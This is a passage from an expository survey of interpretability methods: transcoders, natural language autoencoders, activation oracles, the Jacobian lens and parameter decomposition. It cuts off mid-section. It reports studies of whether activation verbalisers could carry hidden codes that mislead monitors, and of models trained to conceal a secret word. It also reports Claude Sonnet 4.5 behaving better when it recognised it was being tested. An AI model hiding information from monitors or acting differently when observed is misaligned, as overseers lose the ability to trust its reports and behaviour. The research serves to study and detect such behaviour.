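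Méloux and colleagues aren't sure that an explanation has to be unique. If several explanations predict a model's behaviour and help people control it, that may be enough for practical purposes. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit wasn't enough to produce a unique explanation. For those who want one, they suggest stricter tests, including one that requires an explanation to account for the parts of the model it leaves out.

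### Tests from 2026

Some researchers still put too much trust in high agreement on outputs. A replacement model can match every output of the original and still omit a step, as the XOR example shows. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for the smallest Qwen-3 model picked the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, and concludes that the quality of the transcoders can't explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing at that size. In the joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, researchers fine-tuned transcoders to bring a GPT-2 replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions did get closer, but slightly more of the influence in the resulting graphs came from error nodes.

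In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested faithfulness more directly by comparing the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs. They found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single MLP neurons. These latents made up over half of all latent activity in the late layers of several models. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was just as high with the neuron-like latents alone, but only about 0.05 with the remaining latents.

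The neuron-like latents were also more likely to reappear when training started from a different seed. Only about 22,000 of one transcoder's million latents had a close match under the new seed, and nearly half of those were neuron-like. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of latents that matched neurons already known to handle addition reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

A low Jacobian score doesn't prove that the other latents are inventions. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a copy of a neuron will match part of it. A real feature that the model stores across many neurons would match less well, for the reason Olah gave. Some of the other latents captured things that no single neuron did, such as particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents these, and their test covers only very small changes to the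 input.

They also looked briefly at two public CLTs. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the same pattern would appear for features that several layers compute together, which CLTs are designed to capture.

Other results are more favourable to transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a model whose true vectors are known. The vectors that transcoders learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which is far from a perfect match but higher than the 0.465 for SAEs. Having to predict a layer's output seems to prevent transcoders from learning some convenient but wrong solutions that SAEs can learn.

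*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides the best test of an intermediate step. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. Graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model showed an "accountant" latent activating latents for "an", which then produced the word. Switching off the latents for the planned noun made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the activity of the planned-noun latents by five helped a great deal, but doing the same to random latents didn't.

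The "accountant" direction might happen to promote "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all the other latents frozen, so that only the direct effect remained. Switching the noun latents off now did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. This is strong evidence that the effect passes through later latents, as drawn in the graph. It doesn't show that the effect passes through the "an" latents in particular, because freezing blocks every indirect route at once. The interventions also made almost no difference when the right word was "a", which the models tend to predict anyway.

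Graphs have helped with image generation too. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used them to choose which latents to change in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. The people judging the images didn't know which latents had been changed. One test tried to override the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing latents chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target latent alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing latents chosen because they tended to be active at the same time. The researchers drew about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the results show that graphs can guide useful interventions but not how often a typical graph is right.

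## Do plain-language translations of activations describe the model?

Interpreting SAE latents and attribution graphs takes trained researchers. Anthropic offers natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as an alternative that is easier to read, because an NLA turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. English can express far more than a fixed list of latents, so an NLA can also be wrong in more ways.

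### From an activation to text and back

An NLA pairs a verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbaliser is prompted to describe the activation, which is inserted into the prompt in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

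Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is an activation scaled to length one, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the FVU. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

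The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the separate words it outputs. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

After a warm-up stage, the FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs the researchers evaluated, including those for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

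Text that explains 70% of the variance must contain a lot of information about the activation. But only the reconstructor uses the text during training, and a person may not get the same information from it.

### Where the readable English comes from

The loss rewards only reconstruction, not readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. They keep the text in English with the warm-up and a penalty on drift.

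For the warm-up, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description of each text snippet without access to any activations. The verbaliser learned to produce this description from the target model's activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description.

The prompt asked Opus for the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting the next words, and for what that model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. One passage on Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Opus wrote that the next words had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The researchers write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They hoped to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, but they did not study this carefully.

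An NLA's text reads like an account of a model's thoughts partly because the researchers asked Opus to imagine one. The style of Opus's descriptions persists to the end of training whatever the activation contains, so that style isn't evidence about the target model.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the penalty on drift discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its warmed-up version. The penalty helps keep the text fluent, but it doesn't check the text against anything.

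The choice of warm-up strongly affects how plausible an NLA's descriptions are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warmed up an NLA on implausible descriptions. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims were judged plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one. Reconstruction training therefore barely favoured the NLA with the more plausible text, and even that NLA's claims were rarely judged plausible.

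Denamganaï proves a more general point. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "French" wherever it should write "German" and the other way round, and the reconstructor swapped the two words back before using the text. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, the new pair gives

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every reconstruction is unchanged, but the text now misleads anyone who reads it normally. This is true of any consistent swap of one text for another, so no FVE, however high, guarantees that a person will understand the text correctly. The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps, and the warm-up and the penalty make large ones unlikely.

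### Testing for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, changing the order of their points and translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Most of the information therefore doesn't depend on exact wording or order. Summarising the descriptions in two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove information that a normal reader would use.

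Paraphrasing a description wouldn't reveal the French and German swap, because the paraphrase would keep the wrong language. Denamganaï's test could reveal some conventions of this sort. Denamganaï took two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma 3 12B, and gave Qwen's descriptions to Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser. Gemma's reconstructor was as good as Qwen's at using these descriptions to recognise true statements about a conversation. When both reconstructors were given Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's did better on some tests, so Gemma's NLA seems to have developed some private conventions.

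### How often the text is wrong

The descriptions contain many false claims, called confabulations, about the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured these by having Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each description and compare them with the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

The count confirmed the pattern described earlier of correct themes and wrong details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage didn't name. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions mainly for themes and repeated claims, and look for independent evidence before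 fully trusting them.

When claims were deleted one at a time, deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to test whether an individual claim was true. Deleting a false claim related to the passage also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Related false claims can therefore help the reconstructor, so training can reinforce them.

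Lek and colleagues found higher error rates as training went on. They retrained NLAs for three open models and tested four that Anthropic had released. A separate language model marked each claim as supported by the input, contradicted by it, or neither. In all four released NLAs, over 75% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. For three of the target models, Lek and colleagues compared different training methods:

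| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The figures are the percentage of claims that the input contradicted or did not support. Flow-NLA is the team's own method.

These descriptions were still useful. Given only a released NLA's description of a passage, a language model could pick the true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. But the details could be wrong. One input gave a singer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could easily choose the right continuation from this description and still be misinformed about the singer's name.

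The figures in the table probably overstate how often NLAs are wrong about the target model. A claim counts as an error if the input doesn't support it, so a correct statement about what the model predicts will come next may be marked wrong. Lek and colleagues say they measure whether the context supports the NLA's text, not whether the text describes the model's computation.

It isn't clear why their error rates rose with training while Anthropic's stayed flat, because the target models, judges and details of training all differed. Both teams found that the writing got worse, and neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

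### Why a false detail can score well

An invented example shows how a false description can have a lower loss than a true one. Suppose an activation is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number represents Korean royal history and the second political intrigue. From the words "Korean royal history", the reconstructor produces (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.40. From "King Jungjong plots against his ministers", it produces (0.8, 0.6), with no error. If the passage never mentioned Jungjong, the second description is false but still has the lower loss. "Korean royal history with political intrigue" might also produce no error, but then its loss would only equal that of the sentence about the king.

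Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the verbaliser may also draw inferences that go beyond the activation. It is a full language model, so it can supply facts such as which kings belong to which dynasty. A linear probe has much less capacity to add information that isn't in the activation.

Lek and colleagues found that the loss can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length one. Without any text, the reconstructor might as well guess that it points right. The squared error is then 0, 4, 2 or 2 depending on the true direction, which averages 2. If the text correctly describes the direction as horizontal, it rules out half the possibilities, but the same guess now has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2.

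Flow-NLA gives the text and a noisy copy of the activation to the reconstructor, which must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps identify the original as right. On all three models, this method kept most of the gain in usefulness while the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm-up.

That is an improvement, but most of Flow-NLA's claims were still unsupported. The example with four directions explains why an NLA might leave out something true, but it is less helpful for explaining why one would add something false. Lek and colleagues also note that they ran the models differently, which limits how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new objective.

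### Steering with edited text

If the text describes something the model uses, editing the text should make it possible to predict a change in behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues passed an original description z and an edited version z′ through the reconstructor, and took the difference as a direction:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

new activation = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation, before scaling, and α sets the strength of the change.

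In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When they used the edit to steer Opus strongly enough at the line break, it stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as one that ended with a comment about its own humour.

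Since the edited text contained "mouse", the direction might have made that word more likely anywhere. A second test avoids this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Opus's activations. Steering with this edit made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

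Both tests show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the verbaliser described the original activation correctly, because the direction comes from the edit and the reconstructor. A useful control would be to make the same edit in a description that wrongly mentions a reward, and see whether the resulting direction works as well.

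Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on the couplet in Opus 4.6. The same method consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may have been part of why it failed in Opus.

### Telling a true account from a false one

Someone who uses an NLA to check on a model needs to reject accounts that are plausible but false. Denamganaï tested whether an NLA's text makes this possible, using 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote short true statements about each conversation and up to eight false versions of each statement, with one or two details changed. Another language model read the NLA's text for a single activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true statement.

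Some false statements are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the reader text from a different conversation. The gain from having the right text is

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the score is the share of false statements that rank below the true one, and the baseline is the score with the wrong text. A baseline of 0.56 and a score of 0.615 give a gain of about 12%.

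The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It was between 92% and 100% when the evidence was the conversation itself. But several methods that used Qwen's NLA had gains of 58 to 74% when the false options were true statements about other conversations. The text usually contains enough information to identify the conversation, but not enough to determine the details.

The NLA may be only partly responsible for this result. Methods that read the activation directly also had gains of no more than about 30% on the harder test, so much of the detail may be missing from that one activation or hard to extract.

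Another of Denamganaï's tests is harder to explain in this way. Models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then answered them again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the original answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. This kind of information would make an NLA worth using, because readers can't get it from the conversation alone.

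### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An older kind of tool answers a researcher's question about an activation instead of writing an open description. One example is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer such questions, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain, the oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the target's activation h changes the oracle's own activation r to

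r + s‖r‖ h/‖h‖

where s is usually 1. The target supplies only a direction, scaled to the length of r. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, so unlike an NLA it doesn't have to rebuild the activation.

An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their verbaliser and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. If someone asks an oracle whether the model believes the user is Russian, it might say yes because that sounds plausible. A mention of Russian in an NLA's text is stronger evidence because no question suggested it.

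Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether tools that translate activations into plain language reveal anything beyond the input text. They studied LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second model without further training. The questions covered simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the input text and the question. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that a tool has read the target model's knowledge.

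Li and colleagues then taught target models facts about made-up people, so that the verbaliser could not already know them. When the facts were also invented, neither LIT nor Patchscopes gave any correct answers. In another version, the people had real countries and foods, shuffled so that they no longer matched what the people's names suggested. The verbaliser's answers fitted the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

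The zero scores are hard to interpret on their own. In a follow-up with no more than ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe scored only 18 to 38%, so the facts may not have been easy to read from the activations.

The reverse experiment, in which only the verbaliser had learned the invented facts, is clearer. A faithful reading of the target's activations should have revealed none of these facts, but LIT still answered 12 to 45% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes 24 to 50%. Lucky guesses explain some of these correct answers, but probably not the higher scores. Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so the two share most of their knowledge and it would be hard to tell which of them supplied a given fact.

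### Secret words and confidence

Activation oracles can sometimes recover information that isn't in the input. In the secret-word test, a target model learns to give hints about a word without ever naming it. An oracle then reads the target's activations on a prompt such as "Hint me" and tries to name the word. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles with 20 possible words and found that they were right on 17 to 65% of samples. Because the prompt doesn't contain the word, the correct answers are good evidence that oracles can read something from activations. But the oracles' wrong answers are worded just as confidently as their correct ones.

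Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal for any of the four. One oracle reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named the secret word "blue" and when it got the word wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked better. This gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

When the researchers already had a list of possible words, they could also have the oracle score each one. Scoring improved accuracy for every oracle, more than doubled it for one, and best separated right answers from wrong ones. But an investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no such list. Accuracy also depended on the layer, with one oracle reaching 41% on activations from three-quarters of the way through the target model but only 6% on activations from halfway through.

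Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse when trained on activations from the very model they had to inspect. They trained oracles for Qwen3-8B on activations from models that were hiding a word. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word.

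Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle, and the failure arose in the oracle's middle and later layers. Perhaps the word was present in every training example and never helped to answer the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse outright when someone asked for the word. Still, the result shows that a reader's own training can cause it to omit information that is present in the activation.

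### Looking for what the model could say

Anthropic's Jacobian lens avoids a trained verbaliser altogether. It looks for directions that make the target model itself more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) defines it with a Jacobian, the kind of table that Olah used in training transcoders. For layer ℓ,

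J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at one token and h_final is the last layer's activation at that token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the description.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the last step directly to an intermediate activation, as if J changed nothing. This works well in late layers but much worse in earlier ones, where the model represents information differently. Averaging over many prompts is meant to find words the model is generally ready to use, rather than an activation's effect in one context.

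The lens is a fixed calculation, so it cannot make up a story. But it always ranks the whole vocabulary, so it produces a top word even when the activation contains nothing the lens can read. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the words are mostly noise. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the paper describes extensions for phrases.

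The researchers tested the lens by swapping one word's direction for another's. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". This result is partly expected, because the lens picks directions for their effect on output words.

Exchanging a word is more informative when the word isn't the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions as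 intermediate steps.

### Less than a tenth of the variance

The researchers use "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation that the lens can describe. They find it by choosing a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25, that add up as closely as possible to the activation. Anthropic says the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a median of about 25 lens directions were active above chance in the middle layers. The variance these directions explained, minus the variance explained by the same number of random directions, never exceeded 10% in any reported layer. In a separate test that used 16 lens directions to describe the model's representation of a single concept, the J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance.

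These percentages depend on how many directions a description may use. There are more lens directions than dimensions, so without a limit they might rebuild almost any activation. An NLA's FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't contradict the 10%, because a trained verbaliser can describe properties that the target model isn't especially ready to put into words.

A component that accounts for a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. The researchers split each concept's representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. They tried to use each one to change which item the model named from a category. Changing the J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect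 fell to zero.

The model also relies on the other 90% or more. After the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token across a range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that needed an unwritten intermediate step fell to near zero when the removal was heaviest. Most SAE latents outside the J-space concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

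Some of the paper's own tests suggest that the lens misses some of the model's thinking, not just routine processing. In one, the researchers gave Sonnet a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the lens as the model read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, Sonnet correctly supplied an adjective, so it was using the property, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens.

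Anthropic reports a similar result for a passage in Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made Claude identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish.

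## Does the model have true units, and would other methods find them?

All these tools get some things about a model right and others wrong, and researchers disagree about what to conclude. Some think a trained network has natural units and better constraints will bring tools closer to them. Others treat any division into parts as an instrument and judge it by what it helps people do. A third group thinks researchers should take apart the weights or study training instead of dividing activations.

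### Matching the model or predicting it

Part of the disagreement is about what makes a description good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a description behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's own. They define explanatory faithfulness by comparing the values that the description gives at each layer with the model's activations there. This standard may still be too lenient, because the cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network would meet it. That transcoder matched the output of both layers perfectly but skipped a step that the network takes.

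Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. In philosophy, "realism" is the view that successful theories describe what is really there, and "instrumentalism" is the view that theories are only tools for prediction. Williams and colleagues fall somewhere between the two, because a decomposition that gets the causes wrong can't provide causal understanding.

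### The case for natural units

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on dictionaries for GPT-4, argues that SAE latents are closer to the network's real units than neurons are, even if they are imperfect. SAE training penalises activity, which in his view is a crude guess about how a network organises information. There are so many sparse ways to rebuild activations that training might easily have settled on meaningless latents, yet many latents make sense. Gao thinks researchers can get closer to the real units by adding constraints one at a time and checking whether the results improve.

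Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect networks that generalise to have structure. A network that had only memorised its training examples would fail on new ones, so one that generalises must have picked up regularities in the data. They therefore think its internal steps amount to an explanation that researchers can extract. They treat people's ability to understand this explanation as a separate conjecture, and say the field can't succeed if it is false.

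Readable latents are weaker evidence than Gao suggests, because SAEs also find them in random networks, and dictionaries trained from different seeds only partly agree. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and they trace circuits using neurons alone. This removes one reason for preferring latents to neurons, although sparsity doesn't make a neuron easy to interpret.

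One critic compares choosing a constraint in advance to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. The critic argues that a wrong guess produces a mess that gives little indication of what to change. Gao replies that this would be right if researchers needed a nearly perfect guess to make any progress, but that SAEs show they don't. He has a point, but "progress" here mostly means that descriptions became simpler or easier to read. It would take a separate test to show whether they also came closer to the model's own units.

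The natural units may also be ones that nobody would think to look for. A researcher who trained a DNA model to have interpretable neurons hoped to find one neuron for each of two known patterns, both 22 base pairs long, but instead found a group of neurons, each active at one position within the patterns. The model handled the patterns well without representing either whole pattern as a single direction. A probe for either pattern might still have been accurate, which would have wrongly suggested that the model had a unit for it.

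### Judging a tool by the task

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to lower the error at a given sparsity, but decided this had taught them little because nobody could tell from an SAE's error how useful it was. They learned more from tasks with a clear result, such as detecting harmful intent. The team now recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

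Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than ordinary steering here. The method was useful even though nobody had established that the direction was one of the model's true units.

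The meaning of the 8% figure still depends on what the direction represents. If the direction also represents something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind's team mentions this possibility and thinks it unlikely. Ruling it out would require knowing what else the direction affects, so even a practical result can depend on whether a description matches the model.

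Some replies were about research strategy. One commenter objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the benefits of their theories before they had them. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. Another commenter defended the team by arguing that most progress comes from modest steps. These arguments don't settle whether models have natural units. The team's impression is that networks contain some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb.

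Joshi and colleagues accept much of the pragmatic approach but ask when success on a stand-in task will carry over to new cases. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two accounts of a network may give the same predictions for every test so far but different ones for the next. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to go beyond reporting a good score and state which alternatives their evidence rules out, though this doesn't require a final list of true features.

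Williams and colleagues offer another reason not to insist on one list of units. Neuroscientists can describe a neuron's firing as a single event in a brain circuit or as the result of ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is uniquely correct, and the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. On this view, it need not be a problem if a small dictionary has one latent where a larger one has several.

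That works well for "dog" and its breeds, but not for absorption. "Starts with S" and "starts with S, except 'short'" contradict each other about "short", so they aren't two levels of one account, and the spelling test on Gemma favoured the first. There can be several good ways to divide a network even though some divisions are wrong.

### Idealisations that mislead

Scientists in every field use descriptions they know to be false. A physicist may calculate how long a tennis ball takes to fall from a table as if there were no air. Philosophers call these descriptions idealisations, and Michael Strevens defends them as a way of showing which factors make no difference to the result. Air hardly affects the tennis ball, but the same formula predicts that a parachute won't slow a fall, which is why an idealisation is most dangerous when the user doesn't know what it ignores.

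Interpretability tools carry this risk because their assumptions are built into the training objective and aren't visible in the output. Lewis Smith, a member of DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, discusses the problem in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Economists know that people aren't always rational but often use theories that assume they are. Smith suspects that interpretability researchers similarly plan their work around assumptions that few of them would defend if asked.

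The philosopher Ernan McMullin pointed out that scientists can often correct a good idealisation by putting back what it left out. For example, adding air resistance to the formula for a falling object improves the predictions and leaves the gravity term unchanged. Widening an SAE's dictionary recovers some of the missing features, but it may also split old latents or add exceptions to them, which changes parts of the existing description.

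### Why activations may be the wrong place to look

Smith distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent many features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent everything this way. He thinks the evidence for the weak form is good. Researchers who catalogue latents often also assume that a person can understand each direction on its own.

Smith gives several reasons for doubt. A program that repeats a step may keep a counter, which has a clear job but needn't correspond to anything in the input or output. If a network had one, reading the passages that activate it might not reveal its purpose. He also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess program could tacitly represent how knights move because many of its routines work together to produce legal moves, without storing the rule anywhere. AlphaZero,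 DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because it searched through many continuations. It represents its decision somewhere but may not represent the reason for it.

On this view, readable features are sometimes by-products of the model's computation. A latent for Arabic text shows that a model recognises Arabic, but not whether it does so from the alphabet or the grammar. These are arguments about what is possible, and Smith says they don't invalidate existing results. He would also be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

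Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model uses in its computations need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), so a blue square gives (1, 1). One later circuit reads "blue", another reads "square", and a third responds only when both are present, so the model uses all three properties. But if a dictionary has a latent for each, with "blue square" pointing along (1, 1), and all three are active at strength 1, the rebuilt activation is (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). To avoid counting the same information twice, the dictionary has to leave something out or give false strengths, even if every latent represents something the model uses.

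### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation it required, but both focused on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version called VPD to a small but complete language model.

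A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. VPD rewrites each matrix as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activation extends along the direction V and writes that amount along the direction U. Δ is the part of W that the subcomponents don't cover, and training keeps it small. The subcomponents and Δ always add up to the original weights, so the decomposition omits nothing. But countless sums give the same W, so the method needs a way to choose between them.

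Suppose W copies an activation of two numbers. We could split W into one part that copies the first number and one that copies the second, or into two parts that copy along the diagonals. If the activation is always (3, 0) or (0, 3), the first split uses one part per input and the diagonal split uses both. VPD favors the split that uses fewer parts per input, much as an SAE favors fewer active latents.

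To decide which parts an input uses, a separate network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, at every token. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. The model's output should hardly change, whichever combination is chosen. The complete objective is

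loss = β₁ × (worst damage an adversary finds) + β₂ × (damage from random settings) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (a penalty on frequent use) + β₅ × (size of Δ)

The βs are weights that the researchers choose. Damage is the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities are identical. The adversary searches for the settings of the supposedly unimportant parts that cause the most damage. The penalty on frequent use discourages solutions in which one subcomponent performs several unrelated functions.

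Requiring every combination to work rules out some false decompositions that look convincing. For example, one could invent a separate component for each training example that reproduces only that example's answer, without looking inside the model. The output would be perfect with all the other components off, but wrong with some of them partly on. The requirement also matters when real components cancel out. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

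### What VPD found in a small model

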